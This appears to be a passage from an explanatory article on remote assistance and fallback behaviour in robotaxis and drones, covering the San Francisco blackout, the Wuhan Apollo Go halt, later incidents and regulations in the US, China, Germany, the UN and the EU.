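The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that these delays could leave a car with outdated advice, and cites research in which a 300 ms delay was enough to make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no research has found the equivalent threshold for remote assistance. The companies reply that their staff don't need to react fast enough to prevent a collision, because the car avoids collisions itself.

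I think the companies are mostly right about millisecond network delays. Waymo's average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", so an extra 100 ms on the network adds little to the total delay. It would be more useful to know how long the slowest requests take, but no company disclosed that. All seven also refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

Whatever the delay, the car has to check that an answer still fits the scene. Waymo describes a car that held back from a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility says in its letter that its system blocks expired commands, which applies the principle of an expiring permission to advice.

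### Final authority and a wrong answer

Every company told Markey that its onboard system would reject dangerous advice, but a US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation found a case in which that protection failed. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

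The remote decision was wrong, and the onboard check did not catch the error. The check can compare a suggested path with the obstacles the sensors detect. It is much less able to catch a wrong answer to a factual question, because the car sent the question when its own judgement was uncertain and so could not reliably verify the answer.

Giving the car the final say protects fairly well against a remote instruction that would steer it into a visible cyclist, but poorly against a wrong answer about whether a bus is loading children. A company could have the car obey "wait" at once but require a second agent's agreement, or clearer evidence of the car's own, before it acts on "go". That would take more staff time, which was already scarce on one evening in San Francisco.

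### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that the car then waits until an agent has dealt with the request.

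The first traffic signals went dark around noon but caused few problems for hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above their usual volume and responses slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections while they waited for answers. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to the depot.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, someone retrieved it. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers. Waymo's earlier account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reported that the company's cars had crossed more than 7,000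 dark signals that day.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that number appears to be Waymo's count of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area and one car can stop several times.

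The network seems to have worked, and neither account describes the cars misreading the signals. The loop failed at the decision stage, where requests waited for people to answer them. A confirmation meant as an extra precaution had become a requirement for the car to move. Standing still protected the passengers and nearby pedestrians, but not whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, raises the worse possibility of a power cut that also takes down wireless communications, so that cars can't reach a remote agent. It calls for emergency plans that cover lost links, overwhelmed remote staff and overwhelmed retrieval crews together.

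### Why a shared cause exhausts the staff

Suppose 800 cars each send a request every 20 minutes of driving on average, and an agent takes 30 s to handle one. About 40 requests arrive each minute, which keeps 20 agents busy. If the requests are independent, 30 agents are enough. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory, about one request in 40 has to wait, and those wait 3 s on average.

Then the traffic lights go out, and each car sends a request after every four minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 60 a minute. Shared among 800 cars, that gives each car one answer every 13.3 minutes. The car drives for four of those minutes and stands still for the other 9.3. In general, while every agent is busy, the average stop lasts

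*R* = *Ns*/*c* − *Z*,

where *N* is the number of cars, *s* the time an agent needs per request, *c* the number of agents and *Z* the driving time between requests. At any moment, about 560 of the 800 cars are blocking a piece of road.

Even with the staff doubled to 60, cars stop for an average of 2.7 minutes. It takes roughly 100 agents to nearly eliminate the queue, over three times the number that was more than enough an hour earlier. If the cars could cross dark junctions without confirmation, the original 30 agents would be enough again.

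Larger fleets can be more exposed when a blackout makes many vehicles request help at once. Independent requests average out, so the number per minute typically varies by about 16% in a fleet that averages 40 and by 5% in one that averages 400. The larger fleet can therefore run with proportionally fewer spare agents, but only if requests are independent, and in a blackout they arrive together. Assuming independence here is the same mistake as multiplying the failure rates of two radio links that share a tunnel to estimate how often both fail.

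According to Waymo's letter, about 70 agents are on duty worldwide for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, though not all of the cars drive at once and not every agent can answer every kind of request. Waymo's four centres can take over one another's work, which helps if one loses power but doesn't add agents when all of them are busy.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer of these requests. The second change seems more important because it reduces the demand on remote staff. According to Zoox's letter, the company tracks its remote staff's workload and takes robotaxis out of service if it gets too high. This works if the company acts before a queue forms, since a car stuck at a junction can't easily leave service.

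Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, and city officials said one response took almost an hour. A fire crew trying to move a car therefore depended on staff the same blackout had overloaded.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

On the evening of March 31, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer as saying that at least 100 cars were affected. Police said nobody was hurt.

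In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger describes a car that jerked as it set off and stopped for good after a turn. According to the screen, help would arrive within about five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. The passenger pressed the emergency button, and a member of staff answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and said help was on its way. The door opened normally, so the passenger got out and left. Other passengers had more trouble reaching staff. One describes, in 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), emergency calls that the system cut off and more than 20 calls to customer service before anyone picked up.

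The cause is less certain than much of the coverage implies. The police cited only a system failure, and Baidu had not published an explanation by early September. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) reports that analysts suspected a fault in either cloud communication or the cars' algorithms had triggered a "safe stop". 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a contributor's article, states outright that the cars lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped where they were. It adds that several following vehicles ran into stopped cars and that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road.

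If the cloud explanation is right, the rule for silence worked as designed, and the cars stopped when messages ceased. The problem was the choice of fallback, which left cars standing in traffic lanes on ring roads. This happened everywhere at once because the cars all relied on one platform.

A car that loses its link but still has working cameras, brakes and steering can use them to do better than stop in its lane. Waymo and Motional describe cars that look for a suitable place to stop. Stopping in the lane makes more sense when the car's perception has failed and it can't tell where the kerb is, so the two faults should have different fallbacks.

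A robotaxi company lets its onboard system keep driving during an outage because it trusts that system more than its network. A safety monitor meant to catch a misbehaving policy can't rely on the same policy to pull over. It needs a separate fallback controller that can steer to the roadside, and verifying that controller is a much bigger task than verifying a brake.

China paused new licences for driverless cars after the incident (S&P Global, *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*). The pause ended in July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, mostly in outer districts with simpler traffic.

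### Empty batteries and closed freeways

The *minimal risk condition* is the stable state, such as being parked at the roadside, that a vehicle reaches when it can't continue. Two later episodes show how heavily this definition relies on unstated assumptions.

*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some Waymo cars apparently ran out of charge and stopped in the road during the gridlock that followed the fireworks on the Fourth of July weekend in 2026. Clearing them took several hours because the recovery crews had to get through the same jam. Nothing in the account suggests a failed link or a slow response. If the reports are right, the failure was in supervising the fleet over the preceding hours. Neither a remote command nor an onboard fallback can pull a car over once its battery is empty, but a remote monitor could have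 watched the charge levels fall and sent cars to park early. Even a slow network would have left plenty of time for that override.

In November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that they cited the cars' behaviour around closed lanes and construction zones, and an incident in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled its software over how it handled closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic.

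Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car. If a car misreads a roadblock with high confidence, it may send no request, and nobody is watching that car for mistakes. Hogan's account doesn't make clear whether the car in the roadblock incident requested help. But a system that depends on the car to request oversight can't be relied on to catch errors the car makes with high confidence.

A police officer waving traffic to a halt is also issuing an override, but it stops a driverless car only if the onboard system recognises the gesture. A stop order sent through a robot's learned policy has the same weakness. A car that can't handle a situation can usually stop on a city street until someone resolves it, but it can't safely do so on a freeway, which is why Waymo built its 2 mph tool and Aurora plans for its trucks to get off the road without help.

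### What the rules require of driverless cars

The United States has no federal standard that limits the latency of remote assistance. Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill that would set one.

California has the most developed state rules. Its 2018 regulations required a driverless test car to have a communication link to a remote operator, and defined the minimal risk condition as a low-risk state that the car enters automatically when its driving system fails. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced a major revision on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the revision adds standards for remote operations personnel and requires wider data reporting. A light vehicle must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without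 one before commercial use.

The California DMV can revoke a permit if a service poses an "unreasonable risk", a term that the rules don't define, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech notes. Regulators can therefore act on a bad fallback even where they have set no numerical limit for it. An instruction may also lead to the fallback. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), which explains its 2025 draft, gives the example of police diverting a driverless truck onto a road outside its approved conditions, where the truck may have to go into a minimal risk condition.

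The contributor's article on Wuhan describes a draft mandatory standard in China, completed on 16 June 2026. When communication is unstable or remote help fails, the onboard system would have to handle the situation itself rather than leave it to remote staff. Of all these rules, this one most directly addresses a halt like the one in Wuhan, provided that regulators don't count stopping in the lane as handling the situation.

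Germany's 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act allows driverless vehicles under a human "technical supervisor", who need not watch continuously. The vehicle must put itself into a minimal risk condition if its radio link drops or someone gains unauthorised access to the link. German law describes that condition as a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. A stop on a busy ring road would probably not meet that description.

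A separate ordinance on remote driving took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. It lets a person outside the vehicle drive it on public roads within approved areas. A lost connection that might not affect a Waymo car would leave a remotely driven car without a driver.

**United Nations.** UN vehicle regulations apply in the many countries that have adopted them, but not in the United States. Regulation 79, on steering, has covered remote-controlled parking since its 2017 amendments. The driver stands within 6 m of the car and holds down a button. If the driver releases the button, moves out of range or loses the signal, the car must stop immediately. The regulation therefore requires an expiring permission, and stopping is a sound fallback because the car is moving very slowly.

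Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves with a driver on board. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop, except in urgent cases. A watchdog timer handles a silent network link in much the same way.

### When a drone loses its link

A rotor drone can hover only until its battery runs down, and a fixed-wing drone has to keep moving, so designers have to choose before take-off what the drone will do if it loses its connection. Common choices are to hover while trying to reconnect, climb to a set height and fly home, or land.

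The European Union's product rules for drones, Regulation 2019/945, require drones in most of the classes they cover to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a failed data link or, if that isn't possible, to end the flight in a way that reduces the effect on people in the air and on the ground. The rules don't prescribe a manoeuvre. Flying home may suit a drone over farmland, but a drone that took off from under a bridge may hit the bridge on the way back.

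The US rules for small drones, known as Part 107 and in force since 2016, require the pilot to check before each flight that the control links work. The pilot must normally keep the drone in sight, which limits how far it can stray.

When a larger drone that shares airspace with other aircraft loses its link, predictability matters more than finding the best manoeuvre. Air traffic controllers can't instruct the drone, but they can move other aircraft out of its way if they know its route. Operators therefore agree on a lost-link procedure with the authorities in advance, and the drone can signal the lost link with a dedicated transponder code, 7400.

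This avoids the two generals problem by setting the plan before the flight. The plan has to suit the drone's location when the link fails, so a long route needs several plans, such as a different landing site for each stretch. The drone also has to keep enough charge to reach the landing site for its current stretch.

Driverless taxi companies could use this idea. If a company gave the fire department a map of where its cars go when they lose contact, crews could plan routes that avoid those places. The map would be accurate only if the cars could reach them, which they often can't in a gridlocked city.
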